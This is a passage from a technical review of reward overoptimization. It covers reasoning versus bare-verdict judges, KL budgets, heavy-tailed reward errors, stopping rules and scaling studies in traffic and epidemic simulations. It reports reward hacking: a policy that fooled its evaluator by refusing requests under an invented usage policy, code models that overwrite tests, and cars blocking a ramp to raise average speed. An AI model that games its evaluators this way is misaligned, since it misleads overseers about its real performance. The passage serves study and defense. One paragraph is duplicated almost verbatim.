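The exception was the smallest policy, where the reasoning judge led by 35 points, well within the uncertainty. A developer who compared the two recipes only on that policy would have called it a tie or chosen the reasoning judge. On the 8-billion-parameter policy, with judges of the same size, the bare-verdict judge led by about 300 points. The small experiment would have misled the developer about both which proxy to use and when to stop.

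Tightening the limit as a precaution would also have had a drawback. In a separate test with a judge that gave only a verdict, the researchers tried five strengths of pull towards the starting policy. The peak gold rating was about 380 with the strongest pull and 1,122 with the weakest.

### Accuracy on a fixed test set

Before training a policy against a proxy, developers usually check the proxy's accuracy on held-out labelled pairs. The reasoning judges did better on this test than the bare-verdict judges, but they usually trained worse policies. A more accurate version of the same judge could also train a worse policy. Over 300 steps, the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge rose from 59.7 to 82.3 per cent, but the version saved at step 250, with 79.2 per cent accuracy, trained a better policy than the final one.

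Raychev and colleagues show why a higher score gives no guarantee. For a pair of stories, let Δ be how much training has raised the log-probability of the story that the gold evaluator prefers, minus the same quantity for the other story. DPO minimises −ln σ(βΔ) when the judge labels the pair correctly and −ln σ(−βΔ) when it labels the pair wrongly, where σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^−*u*) and β sets the pull towards the starting policy. The second expression exceeds the first by exactly βΔ, so a wrong label changes the gradient by

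$$\beta\,\nabla_\theta \Delta,$$

where θ stands for the policy's parameters. This quantity differs from pair to pair, and accuracy on a test set counts every mistake the same.

In a hypothetical case, one judge errs on 20 per cent of pairs, in no particular pattern, and another errs on 15 per cent, always in favour of stories with a twist ending. The first judge's mistakes push the policy in many directions and partly cancel. The second judge's mistakes all push the policy towards twists, so it writes more of them, which creates more pairs on which the judge errs. The second judge is more accurate on the test set but may train the policy much less well. The training procedure in these experiments also discarded pairs on which a judge's verdicts cancelled out, so two judges could differ in which stories the policy learned from. The researchers offer this as a possible explanation and did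 not measure how much of the gap it accounts for.

Other work has also found that a judge's accuracy can fail to predict the quality of the policy. *R-Align* (2026) describes two judges with similar benchmark accuracy, each used to train an 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy improved and the other collapsed across general, science, coding and instruction-following tests. The policy that collapsed was trained with the larger judge, which had 32 billion parameters compared with the other's 14 billion. Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that, among models of the same size, the accuracy of the reward implicit in the policy had no discernible relation to the policy's quality.

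Test-set accuracy is still useful. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, treats it as necessary but not sufficient for good reinforcement learning, and as a strong guide for best-of-*n* sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adjusts the measure by weighting each mistake by the harm it would do in training. The weighted scores usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

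Small-scale validation on fixed test pairs is weaker evidence because the policy keeps changing what it writes. Training a small policy against the judge is a better check, since the judge then scores stories from a policy that is being optimized. But a larger policy may write kinds of stories that the small one never wrote, and the small run can't reveal the judge's mistakes on those.

### How far to trust the gold ratings

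All of these ratings depend on a learned evaluator, which policies can learn to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a 120-billion-parameter model as the gold evaluator and trained policies for up to 1,200 steps on general requests. Judges that gave only a verdict, without reasoning, led to severe reward hacking at every size, and larger judges only delayed it. Policies trained with reasoning judges that had first learned to imitate the gold evaluator's reasoning reached high gold scores.

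When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the policy had learned to fool the gold evaluator. The policy refused the request, invented a usage policy that forbade it, and added a note praising the refusal. Gold scores had risen slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then much faster, an apparent breakthrough that came from the policy discovering this exploit. Repeatedly rewriting the evaluator's instructions did not stop the exploit.

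These results partly agree with those of Raychev and colleagues. Reasoning judges trained only by reinforcement learning led to reward hacking in both their experiments and those of Liu and colleagues. The two studies differed in task, training method and length of run, and judges that gave only a verdict failed in one but not the other, so neither type of judge is reliably safer.

A rising gold curve under bare verdicts may therefore overstate how much the policy has improved. When a 4-billion-parameter policy was paired with a judge of the same size, 94 per cent of the stories from the best bare-verdict copy began with the same line. Readers would probably object to that repetition, but the gold evaluator, which was shown stories two at a time, rated the copy highly. The gold evaluator was also a bare-verdict model from the same family, Qwen3, as the judges and policies, so some of the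 bare-verdict advantage may reflect preferences that these models share.

Raychev and colleagues checked part of the result with a different judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It compared the best copies from the two recipes on 40 prompts in each of two pairings, and chose the bare-verdict policy's story in 42 of 80 cases, which the researchers call inconclusive. The gold rating gaps of 135 and 269 points imply about 27 and 33 wins out of 40, but the actual counts were 17 and 25. The second judge evidently did not fully share the gold evaluator's preferences, and the researchers did not ask human readers.

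The check compared the two recipes at their best, so it provides little evidence about when the policies peaked. The main weakness in the evidence on timing is that the researchers trained each combination only once. They calculated uncertainty intervals by resampling the stored comparisons, which doesn't show how much a peak would move if they repeated the training. The shift from step 320 to step 130 is large compared with the ten-step gaps between ratings, but with one run per size, it could still be partly due to chance.

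### Steps, KL divergence and other policy sizes

The result doesn't directly contradict the 2022 finding, because the two experiments measured optimization differently. Gao and colleagues located the peak by KL divergence. In their runs, the larger policy diverged less per step, so a peak at the same divergence would have come at a later step. The larger policies in the 2026 experiment peaked earlier. The two experiments also used different training methods and different kinds of reward model.

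Converting the 2026 peaks into KL divergence would settle whether the results conflict, but the surviving KL records aren't reliable enough. The researchers' software smoothed some of them before saving, and some values are negative, which a true KL divergence can't be. The 8-billion-parameter policy may have moved as far by step 130 as the 4-billion-parameter policy had by step 320. If so, a KL budget would have transferred between the two policies even though a step limit did not.

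The 2022 experiments are evidence against a simple rule based on relative size. One comparison used a 3-billion-parameter reward model with policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, so the reward model went from two and a half times the policy's size to half of it. In the table above, the peak moved over roughly that range of relative sizes, but Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence at the peak hardly changed.

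Another experiment found that policies of different sizes exploited a weak proxy to a similar extent. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions, using a weak model to check each answer against a list of criteria. Three stronger models made the same checks to provide the reference reward. At all three sizes, the stronger models unanimously rejected about 39 per cent of the criteria newly credited by the weak model early in training, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points by the end. These were also single runs.

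Exploitation varied much less. At all three sizes, the stronger models unanimously rejected about 39 per cent of newly credited criteria early in training, and that share rose about 25 percentage points by the end.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a stopping signal that a developer can compute separately for each policy. The policy writes answers while it can see the criteria, and the developer measures how much less probable those answers become when the criteria are hidden. This gap shrinks while the policy is learning to meet the criteria unprompted, but it stopped shrinking partway through training with a weak checker. In the four main runs, all with 7-billion-parameter policies, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the reference reward's peak, and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies showed the same pattern. The weak checker's own reward kept rising until the end of training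 or very close to it.

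## What KL budgets and stopping rules can guarantee

Experiments like the one in which the largest policy peaked earliest describe only the models that researchers trained, but a mathematical guarantee would hold for a model of any size that meets its assumptions. Three theoretical results offer partial guarantees for KL budgets and stopping rules. Each requires the developer to know something about the proxy in advance, so its practical value depends on whether the developer can get that knowledge from a weaker model.

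### A very high score for almost no divergence

Developers set KL budgets hoping that a policy close to its starting point will stay where the proxy is accurate. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that this can fail however small the budget is. They treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and their result depends on how often the starting policy produces outputs with extreme errors.

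A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows, and light-tailed otherwise. Wealth is heavy-tailed, since some people are many thousands of times richer than average. Nobody is ten times as tall as the average person, so human height is light-tailed.

If the starting policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed and have a finite average, then for any target average score and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget. If the scores are light-tailed, the budget limits how far the average score can rise, and that limit shrinks to zero as the budget does.

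The proof for heavy tails constructs the policy. Let *q* be the probability that the starting policy's output scores above some high value *t*. The new policy raises this probability to ε and otherwise leaves the relative probabilities of outputs alone. The KL divergence is then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \varepsilon \ln\frac{\varepsilon}{q} + (1-\varepsilon)\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-q}.$$

If the tail follows *q* = *t*⁻² and *t* is 1,000,000, the starting policy produces an output scoring above *t* once in a trillion attempts. Raising that probability to ε = 0.001 makes the first term of the KL divergence 0.001 × ln(10⁹) ≈ 0.0207 nats. The second term subtracts about 0.001, so the total is about 0.0197 nats. The average proxy score rises by about 1,000 even if these outputs score barely above a million. The other 999 outputs in every thousand have the same distribution as before.

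With an exponential tail, *q* = *e*⁻ᵗ, the same change requires far more KL divergence. The logarithm of 1/*q* is now a million instead of about 28, so the first term alone is almost 1,000 nats. The table gives the KL divergence needed to raise the average score by about 1,000 for each tail.

| Score that the favoured outputs exceed | How often the new policy produces them | KL divergence if *q* = *t*⁻² | KL divergence if *q* = *e*⁻ᵗ |
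|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1.5 nats | about 1,000 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 nats | about 1,000 nats |
| 100,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 nats | about 1,000 nats |

A policy can raise its average score by *c* by moving a probability of about *c*/*t* onto outputs that score about *t*. If those outputs originally had probability *q*, this requires a KL divergence of roughly (*c*/*t*) ln(1/*q*). When the score distribution has a heavy tail, ln(1/*q*) grows more slowly than *t*, so the required divergence falls towards zero as *t* increases. With an exponential tail, the two grow at the same rate and the divergence stays at about *c* nats. In the heavy-tailed case, the policies with the smallest divergence are also the hardest to catch, because they hack least often.

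"Catastrophic" in the paper's title refers only to training that fails to improve the true reward. If the true reward is light-tailed, a tiny KL budget keeps it close to its starting value, so it can end up no higher than before training even as the proxy rises without limit. The theorem does not quantify the harm that one bad output in a thousand might do.

Gao and colleagues made a similar point informally in 2022, remarking that an extremely small but well-aimed change could substantially alter a policy's behaviour within a small KL budget. Their own curves describe what happened when ordinary training used the KL budget, rather than the worst outcome the budget allows.

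### What a budget does limit

A KL budget limits how common a rare kind of output can become. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which analyses training on automatically checked answers, states that hacks stay rare if they were rare under the starting policy and the KL bound is also small. Neither condition is enough alone. By the formula above, a budget of 10 nats would allow a kind of output that starts at one in a trillion to grow to about 39 per cent of all outputs.

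Picking the best of 60,000 answers also uses about 10 nats, but it can't multiply the probability of any output by more than 60,000. An output that had a one-in-a-trillion chance therefore still has less than a one-in-ten-million chance. A developer who knows only that a policy has moved 10 nats can't tell which of these situations applies.

A blog post on the theorem, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, suggests limiting that ratio directly, by capping how much more likely any action can become. According to the post, this still gives a positive true reward when errors are heavy-tailed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL divergence with a related measure, Rényi divergence. The best policy under a KL penalty raises probabilities exponentially with the reward, but under a Rényi penalty only as a power of the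 reward. The paper proves that a fixed Rényi budget limits how far the proxy can be inflated for some tails heavier than exponential. The proof does not extend to power-law tails like the one in the table, so a developer would still have to know the tail's rough shape.

Kwa and colleagues proved that a bad policy exists, but training may never find it, because a once-in-a-trillion output will probably never be sampled and reinforced. They thought it more likely that, under an ordinary KL penalty, the proxy reward and the divergence would both grow, which could allow the true reward to grow as well.

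They were more worried about a fixed KL budget. In their informal sketch, a policy can vary the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it hacks and how extreme those hacks are. Once extreme hacks supply most of the proxy score, hacking less often would lower the score a lot, while writing worse ordinary answers would lower it only a little. The policy would therefore tend to reduce KL divergence by letting the quality of its ordinary answers fall. The argument is plausible, but nobody has shown a language model doing this. Experiments on a small model that never happens to produce an extreme output can't test the argument, whereas a more capable model might find a way to produce one.

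### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (word fragments). They also used the larger reward model to score 16,000 short texts written by a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The scores mostly followed a bell curve, which has light tails, but the evidence was ambiguous for the larger reward model's scores on random tokens. The researchers gave more weight to its scores on the chat model's texts, because a chat model is a more realistic starting policy than one that generates random tokens.

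Sampling gives little information about outputs too rare to appear in the sample, so they also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method that attackers use to break chatbots' safeguards. The search found nothing that would help a policy hack the reward. The best sequence scored about 2.2, but the chat model was so unlikely to write it that producing it 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats. That would raise the average score by less than 0.03, far less than a policy could gain with the same KL divergence by favouring its better answers.

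This is somewhat reassuring about those two reward models, but the search covered only a minute fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The measurements were also of the proxy score, not the error itself. The researchers took them as strong evidence about the error but not as proof, because heavy tails in the true reward and the error could in principle cancel.

Light-tailed error doesn't rule out overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward rise indefinitely. Yet the gold reward in the 2022 experiments rose and then fell. They favor the explanation that the errors were not independent, because answers that the reward model badly overrated also tended to be bad.

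They give an example in which a small dependence between the proxy's error and the true reward is enough to limit what selection can achieve. Suppose the true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy measures it perfectly except when it is between −1 and 1, where the proxy adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The noise averages zero at every level of true reward, so the proxy is unbiased. But an output with a very high proxy score almost certainly has a true reward between −1 and 1, because noise large enough to produce that score is much more likely than an equally high true reward. Selecting harder on the proxy therefore never raises the average true reward much above 1.

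A developer needs to know how reward errors are distributed among outputs that the starting policy almost never writes, and whether those errors coincide with bad outputs. A sample of a million outputs can describe the tail of this distribution down to events of about one in a million, and any extrapolation beyond that is a guess. The tail also depends on the starting policy, so a measurement made with a small policy may not hold for a larger one, which may assign much higher probability to an elaborate exploit that the small policy would produce only by accident.

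Bounded rewards avoid the problem of unlimited scores, and many developers already use them, for instance when a program scores an answer 1 for passing tests and 0 for failing. But a bounded reward can misrepresent the task. Kwa and colleagues point out that capped rewards would give a stock-trading system no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Useless and harmful selection

How a heavy tail damages the true reward is easier to see in a simpler setting without training. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, consider a large set of candidates, each with a goal value and a measured value equal to the goal value plus an error. They keep only the candidates with the highest measured values and examine how well the two values correlate among them. As selection gets stricter, the correlation falls to zero under the weak form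 of Goodhart's law, making further selection useless, and becomes negative under the strong form, making further selection harmful.

They first assume that the goal is evenly distributed between 0 and 1 and that errors follow an exponential distribution, independently of the goal. Once an exponential error has passed some value, it exceeds that value by the same average amount, whatever the value is. So once the bar is high enough that every survivor needed a large error, the margin by which a candidate clears it is uninformative about its goal value. The average goal value levels off, which is the weak form. When goal and error both follow bell curves, the correlation also tends to zero, but so slowly that selection remains useful for a very long time.

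A power-law error, by contrast, that exceeds some value does so by an average amount proportional to that value. A bad candidate needs a larger error than a good one to reach the cutoff score, so if it passes, it tends to pass by more. The highest scores among the candidates that pass therefore go disproportionately to the worst ones. In the case the researchers plotted, the average goal value rose as selection tightened, then fell sharply to its level without selection.

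The turning point can come early. For power-law errors and a bounded goal, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule relating it to the overall correlation between measurement and goal. With a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49 per cent can be counterproductive. With 0.99, the limit is the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires 0.99995. Few reward models come close to that, and best-of-1,000 sampling is stricter still, keeping only the top 0.1 per cent. Since best-of-*n* sampling has repeatedly improved language models well beyond these limits, the reward models' errors presumably don't follow a power law, at least over the range researchers have tested.

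The turning point can also come very late. In one plotted case, where the goal had a power-law tail thinner than the error's, selection became harmful only at about the best candidate in four million. A developer who tested the measure by picking the best of 60,000 would have seen steady improvement. The threshold follows from simple formulas, and stronger selection alone is enough to cross it, with no change in the system's capabilities or motives.

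Summary statistics such as the error's mean and variance can fail to reveal that strict selection is dangerous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every goal value, yet strict selection drives the average goal value towards minus infinity. This happens because worse outcomes have heavier-tailed errors, so extreme measured values come increasingly from terrible outcomes.

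Their simulated recommendation system shows a milder version. It suggests items to a user whose taste drifts towards what the system has already shown, and the satisfaction measure underestimates that drift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, measured and actual satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest measured satisfaction (61,099) had an actual satisfaction of 986, while the best available version would have reached 56,539.

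Most of these results assume that the error is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption and finds that the effect of the tail can reverse. In one family of dependent errors, a lighter tail made the goal fall to zero faster. A developer who had measured the tail correctly would still need to know how the error depends on the goal.

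*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Developers can't write down the true goal of a general-purpose system, so they can't calculate how its proxy's errors are distributed. The paper treats the strong form of Goodhart's law as a plausible default for such systems and calls for a principled limit on optimization, such as stopping early to leave a safety margin.

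Their argument that the breaking point cannot be calculated beforehand is convincing, but it does not rule out finding that point during training by having people judge samples, which works when the decline is gradual. Their claim that the strong form is the default is less convincing because it extends theorems about particular distributions to systems whose distributions they say are unknowable. If the breaking point is unknown, it is also impossible to tell whether the margin they propose stops short of it.

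### A budget that grows with the data

Aouad and colleagues proposed a KL budget based on the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, which every developer knows. Their theory treats post-training as choosing from a large pool of answers. Each answer has a gold reward drawn independently from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ, and is relevant to a given prompt with probability *p*. The developer has *M* comparisons between pairs of answers, chosen without knowing the rewards or the prompt. The developer may move the policy at most *K* nats from a starting policy that does not depend on reward.

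Two separate limits apply to the gain in gold reward. One comes from the KL budget. For any positive number *s*, the gain can't exceed

$$\frac{K}{s} + \frac{s\,\sigma^2}{2},$$

and the choice of *s* that makes this smallest, √(2*K*)/σ, gives a limit of σ√(2*K*). The second term is where the bell curve enters. It comes from averaging *e* raised to *s* times the reward, and for a heavy-tailed reward that average would be infinite and the bound would say nothing. The result therefore assumes away the kind of tail that defeats a KL budget in the first theorem.

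The other limit comes from the data. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to a given prompt. The developer has no information about any others, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The expected maximum of *N* draws from a bell curve exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 ln *N*), which leads to a similar limit with the logarithm of the data in place of *K*. Together,

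$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The researchers also proved that a suitable set of comparisons and a suitable proxy achieve this up to a constant factor, even with noisy labels. Beyond a budget of about ln(*pM*), there is no more information for extra divergence to use, so they recommend increasing *K* with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

The budget grows slowly with the number of comparisons. If one answer in a hundred is relevant to a typical prompt, 100,000 comparisons support a budget of about 7.6 nats, and a million support about 9.9. Ten times the data therefore raises the ceiling on the gain by only 14 per cent. The slow growth also limits the effect of errors in *p*, which is hard to measure. A tenfold error shifts the budget by only 2.3 nats.

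These budgets are for a method that uses KL divergence efficiently. The 2022 experiments showed that reinforcement learning needs far more, so a developer who limited it to 8 or 10 nats would probably stop the run long before it had gained much. The formula could still predict how the right budget changes with more data if we also assume that the excess stays proportionate.

The theorem also gives the point at which further optimization stops raising the gold reward, but the gold reward need not start falling there. In the theorem's construction, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons. Optimizing such an estimate harder never makes the policy worse, so a budget that is too large adds nothing but does no harm. Real reward models make additional errors, which cause the fall in gold reward and which the formula does not bound.

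In the experiments, the researchers fitted peak gold reward with a constant plus a multiple of √(ln *M*). With noisy labels, about a third of which were reversed, this curve explained 95 to 96 per cent of the variation for the two smaller proxies, slightly less than with clean labels. The researchers did not test the largest proxy with noisy labels. Curves that grew with *M* or √*M* fitted much worse. The pattern was the same when the researchers replaced best-of-*n* sampling with exponential reweighting of the sampled answers, which imitates an ideal form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

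Gold rewards did not quite follow the bell curve that the theory assumes. The researchers chose four prompts without looking at the scores and plotted the gold rewards of 8,192 answers to each. All four distributions had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones, and the prompt about motivational stories departed furthest from a bell curve. The fitted curve evidently works even when the rewards depart somewhat from the assumption.

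The fits test the height of the peak, but the recommended budget concerns its location. Every policy in the experiments was also a reweighting of at most 8,192 answers per prompt from one fixed 4-billion-parameter model. Such a reweighting can move at most about 9 nats from the unweighted sample, and an exploit that the model writes once in a million attempts would seldom appear among those answers. The experiments were therefore unlikely to reveal the failures that a heavy tail produces.

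A smaller model could help a good deal with this rule. The developer knows *M* exactly, can estimate σ by scoring samples from the large starting policy, and can check the logarithmic trend on small proxies with little compute. It is less clear that the trend holds for a stronger policy, because the researchers varied the size of the proxy but not the size of the policy.

### Policies as points, rewards as directions

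The third result concerns when to stop optimizing and does not use KL divergence. Karwowski and colleagues studied small environments with a fixed list of situations and actions, such as a grid that an agent moves around. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving later steps less weight. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, usually in many dimensions. Each corner represents a policy that never randomizes.

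This description is useful because it makes a policy's expected reward a weighted sum of the policy's coordinates. Each reward therefore corresponds to a direction in the space, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two rewards disagree. If the angle is zero, both rewards rank all policies identically.

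Training on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true reward also rises linearly. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the polytope. No policies lie beyond it, so the policy moves along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy fastest. If that direction is more than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true reward starts to fall.

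Suppose the policy moves on a plane where the proxy increases fastest due east and the true reward increases fastest 60 degrees north of east. Each unit travelled east raises the proxy by 1 and the true reward by 0.5. If a wall then turns the policy 50 degrees to the south, each further unit still raises the proxy by 0.64 but lowers the true reward by 0.34, because the new direction is 110 degrees from the one in which the true reward increases fastest. If the wall had turned the policy 50 degrees to the north instead, each unit would have raised the proxy by the same 0.64 and the true reward by 0.98.

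The true reward rises in a straight line until the wall, so measuring it before then can't predict the turn. The decline after the turn is also straight, so whether it counts as gradual depends on how steep it is and how often the developer measures it. Longer training reaches more faces, and the proxy's rate of increase can only fall from one to the next, so each turn is more likely than the last to send the true reward down.

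This account differs from the smooth humps in the 2022 experiments but is compatible with them, because a path with many small turns would look like a curve, especially when averaged over thousands of prompts. The geometry also allows abrupt differences between runs. In an example with two situations and two actions, a modest change in the proxy's angle sent fully trained policies to a different corner, with a much lower true reward.

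### Stopping at the turn

The proxy itself gives a signal at the wall, because its rate of increase drops. Karwowski and colleagues turned this into a stopping rule. Suppose the developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Training should stop when

$$\frac{\text{increase in expected proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved in the polytope}} < \sin\theta \times \text{length of the proxy's direction}.$$

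In the example, the proxy's direction has length 1 and θ is 60 degrees, so the limit is sin 60° ≈ 0.87. The rate is 1 east of the starting point, so training continues. At the wall, the rate drops to 0.64 and training stops, just before the true reward would have begun to fall.

Moving in a direction *φ* degrees from the proxy raises the proxy at the rate cos *φ*. The true reward could lie θ degrees from the proxy on the opposite side, and so *φ* + θ degrees from the direction of travel. It falls if that angle exceeds 90 degrees, which happens exactly when cos *φ* is less than sin θ. As long as the rate stays above sin θ, no true reward within θ degrees of the proxy can fall.

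If the bound on the angle is correct, the guarantee therefore covers every true reward within that angle. When the proxy's rate of increase only falls during training, the rule also picks the best stopping point on the path for the least favourable of these rewards. If the rate sometimes rises again, the rule may stop training too soon, but it still prevents the true reward from declining.

The drawback is that the rule also stops at the northward wall, because the proxy slows there just as much as at the southward one. The developer then misses a stretch where the true reward would have risen almost twice as fast as before.

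Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the problem arises and what is lost by preventing it. They generated grids, branching trees and random environments with up to 512 situations, and paired each true reward with proxies at various angles from it. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the 30,400 data points. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time when it was given the correct angle.

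Stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of true reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was highest on a grid where the agent had to walk past a cliff and might slip. In the random environments the average loss was about 10 per cent but the median was only about 0.1 per cent, because most runs lost almost nothing and a minority lost a great deal. About four-fifths of the data points showed no decline in true reward to prevent, so much of the loss came from stopping early when it was unnecessary. The researchers therefore recommend the method for cases where avoiding the decline is essential.

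They also outline a way to recover some of the loss. When the rule stops training, the developer could collect more information about the true reward, correct the proxy, tighten the bound on the angle, and resume. If each round makes the proxy more accurate and the bound stays valid, this procedure ends at the best policy for the true reward. It resembles refreshing a reward model between rounds of training, except that the stopping rule determines when to refresh it.

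Applying any of this to a language model would be difficult because each situation is the entire text so far, which gives the polytope too many dimensions to list. Even in their small environments, the researchers had to approximate the path. They suggest estimating a policy's coordinates from sampled behaviour, but acknowledge that this may take a lot of computation and give noisy estimates.

In these experiments, the number of situations in an environment had no significant effect on how far the true reward fell. Larger angles between the proxy and the true reward led to larger falls, and the true reward tended to peak earlier. A developer who could measure this angle reliably on a small system might therefore worry less about size. But adding squares to a grid doesn't make an agent more capable, so this is weak evidence about larger policies.

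The outcome then depends on the bound on the angle. The developer loses reward unnecessarily if the bound is too large. If it is too small, the guarantee disappears, and the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. If the developer in the example had believed the angle was at most 30 degrees, the limit would have been 0.5. The rate of 0.64 at the wall would have been above that limit, so training would have continued while the true reward fell.

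In principle the angle depends on the task and not on the model, because the polytope contains every possible policy, including those that no current model could learn. In practice, a developer would estimate it by having experts judge the behaviour of existing policies. Suppose the proxy for a coding task is the number of tests passed, and a small model writes only honest programs, good or bad. The proxy and the true reward would agree closely on these programs, so the estimated angle would be small. But they disagree about programs that overwrite the tests, which the small model never writes. A stopping rule based on that estimate would let a larger model train past the point where the true reward starts to fall.

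## Sudden changes of behaviour in simulated traffic and epidemic control

Reinforcement learning has produced real cases like the hypothetical coding model that overwrites tests only once it is large enough. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was the first systematic study of how reward hacking changes as a policy becomes more capable. In several of its simulations, small networks trained on a flawed proxy earned a reasonable true reward. Larger networks trained on the same proxy learned a different behaviour, and the true reward dropped sharply.

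### Nine flawed proxies

The experiments used four simulations. In the traffic simulation, the policy controls the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among many simulated human drivers. It sees only the positions and speeds of its own cars and of those directly ahead and behind. One road layout has an on-ramp joining a highway, and another narrows from four lanes to one. The epidemic simulation models COVID-19 in a population based on Austin, Texas. Each day the policy sees test results, but not the true number of infections, and raises, lowers or keeps the level of social-distancing rules. In the third simulation the policy plays the Atari game Riverraid, and in the fourth it gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.

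For these simulations, Pan and colleagues built nine proxy rewards with three kinds of flaw. A misweighted proxy includes everything that matters but gives part of it the wrong weight. A proxy with an ontological error replaces one quantity with another that seems to express the same idea, such as high average speed instead of short commutes. A proxy with a scope error measures too small an area or too short a period. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

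They then trained networks of different widths and depths on each proxy, varying the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and scored each network by the true reward.

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Was there a sharp transition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
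| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Gives health too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
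| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those five it fell abruptly at some network size.

### The highway merge

The best-known transition comes from the on-ramp simulation, where the developer wants short commutes and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. *Aligning Massive Models* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that this proxy was the simulator's default reward, so it was not contrived to fail.

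Small networks learned to merge onto the highway while slowing the other cars slightly. Steinhardt recalled that somewhat larger ones timed the merge more smoothly. Beyond a certain size, the networks stopped the self-driving car on the ramp and never merged. Cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, and because they greatly outnumbered the cars on the ramp, the average speed rose. But the average commute became much longer because the people on the ramp were stuck.

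Suppose 20 cars each have a kilometre to travel. If they all merge smoothly and drive at 20 metres per second, each trip takes 50 seconds. If two cars instead wait on the ramp and the other 18 drive at 25 metres per second, the average speed rises to 22.5 metres per second, and those 18 trips take 40 seconds. But once the two cars have waited ten minutes, the average trip time across all 20 cars is 96 seconds, and it keeps rising while they wait.

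A trend line through the smaller networks' results would have predicted an even smoother merge, with higher speeds and shorter commutes. Speeds did rise, so a developer who checked only speed, the proxy, would have thought the trend had continued.

Stopping a car takes very little skill, so this exploit was probably not too complicated for the small networks to carry out. Steinhardt noted that blocking the ramp maximises average speed. The small networks therefore had their cars merge because they had optimized this proxy imperfectly. Pan and colleagues treat network size as one factor in how many policies training can effectively search, but they did not test why only the larger networks found this one. One possible reason is that a car that slows on the ramp before merging may disrupt traffic more than one that merges promptly, so training would have to pass through lower-scoring policies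 to reach the exploit. Whatever the reason, a developer can't rule out an exploit in a larger model just because a small model could easily have carried it out and didn't.

### Restrictions before visible infections

In the epidemic case, the proxy rewards low infection and light restrictions but ignores political cost, which the true reward includes. The larger network imposed strict rules much earlier than the smaller one. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but imposing strict rules when the public could see few signs of infection might provoke unrest.

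The smaller networks had achieved reasonable true rewards without reward hacking. A trend line through their results would have predicted a gradually better balance between health and the economy, at a political cost that stayed tolerable. The prediction about health and the economy would have been correct. A developer tracking intensive-care use and restrictions would have considered the larger network a success, and some governments might agree. How bad its policy is depends on how much political cost should count, so this failure is less clear-cut than a car that never moves.

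In the insulin case, the true reward declined without a sudden transition. The true reward represents the preferences of a patient who needs cheap treatment, while the proxy measures only medical risk. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found that the larger network's treatment cost more overall. A developer who tracked costs across several network sizes could have predicted this.

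### More training, finer control and better information

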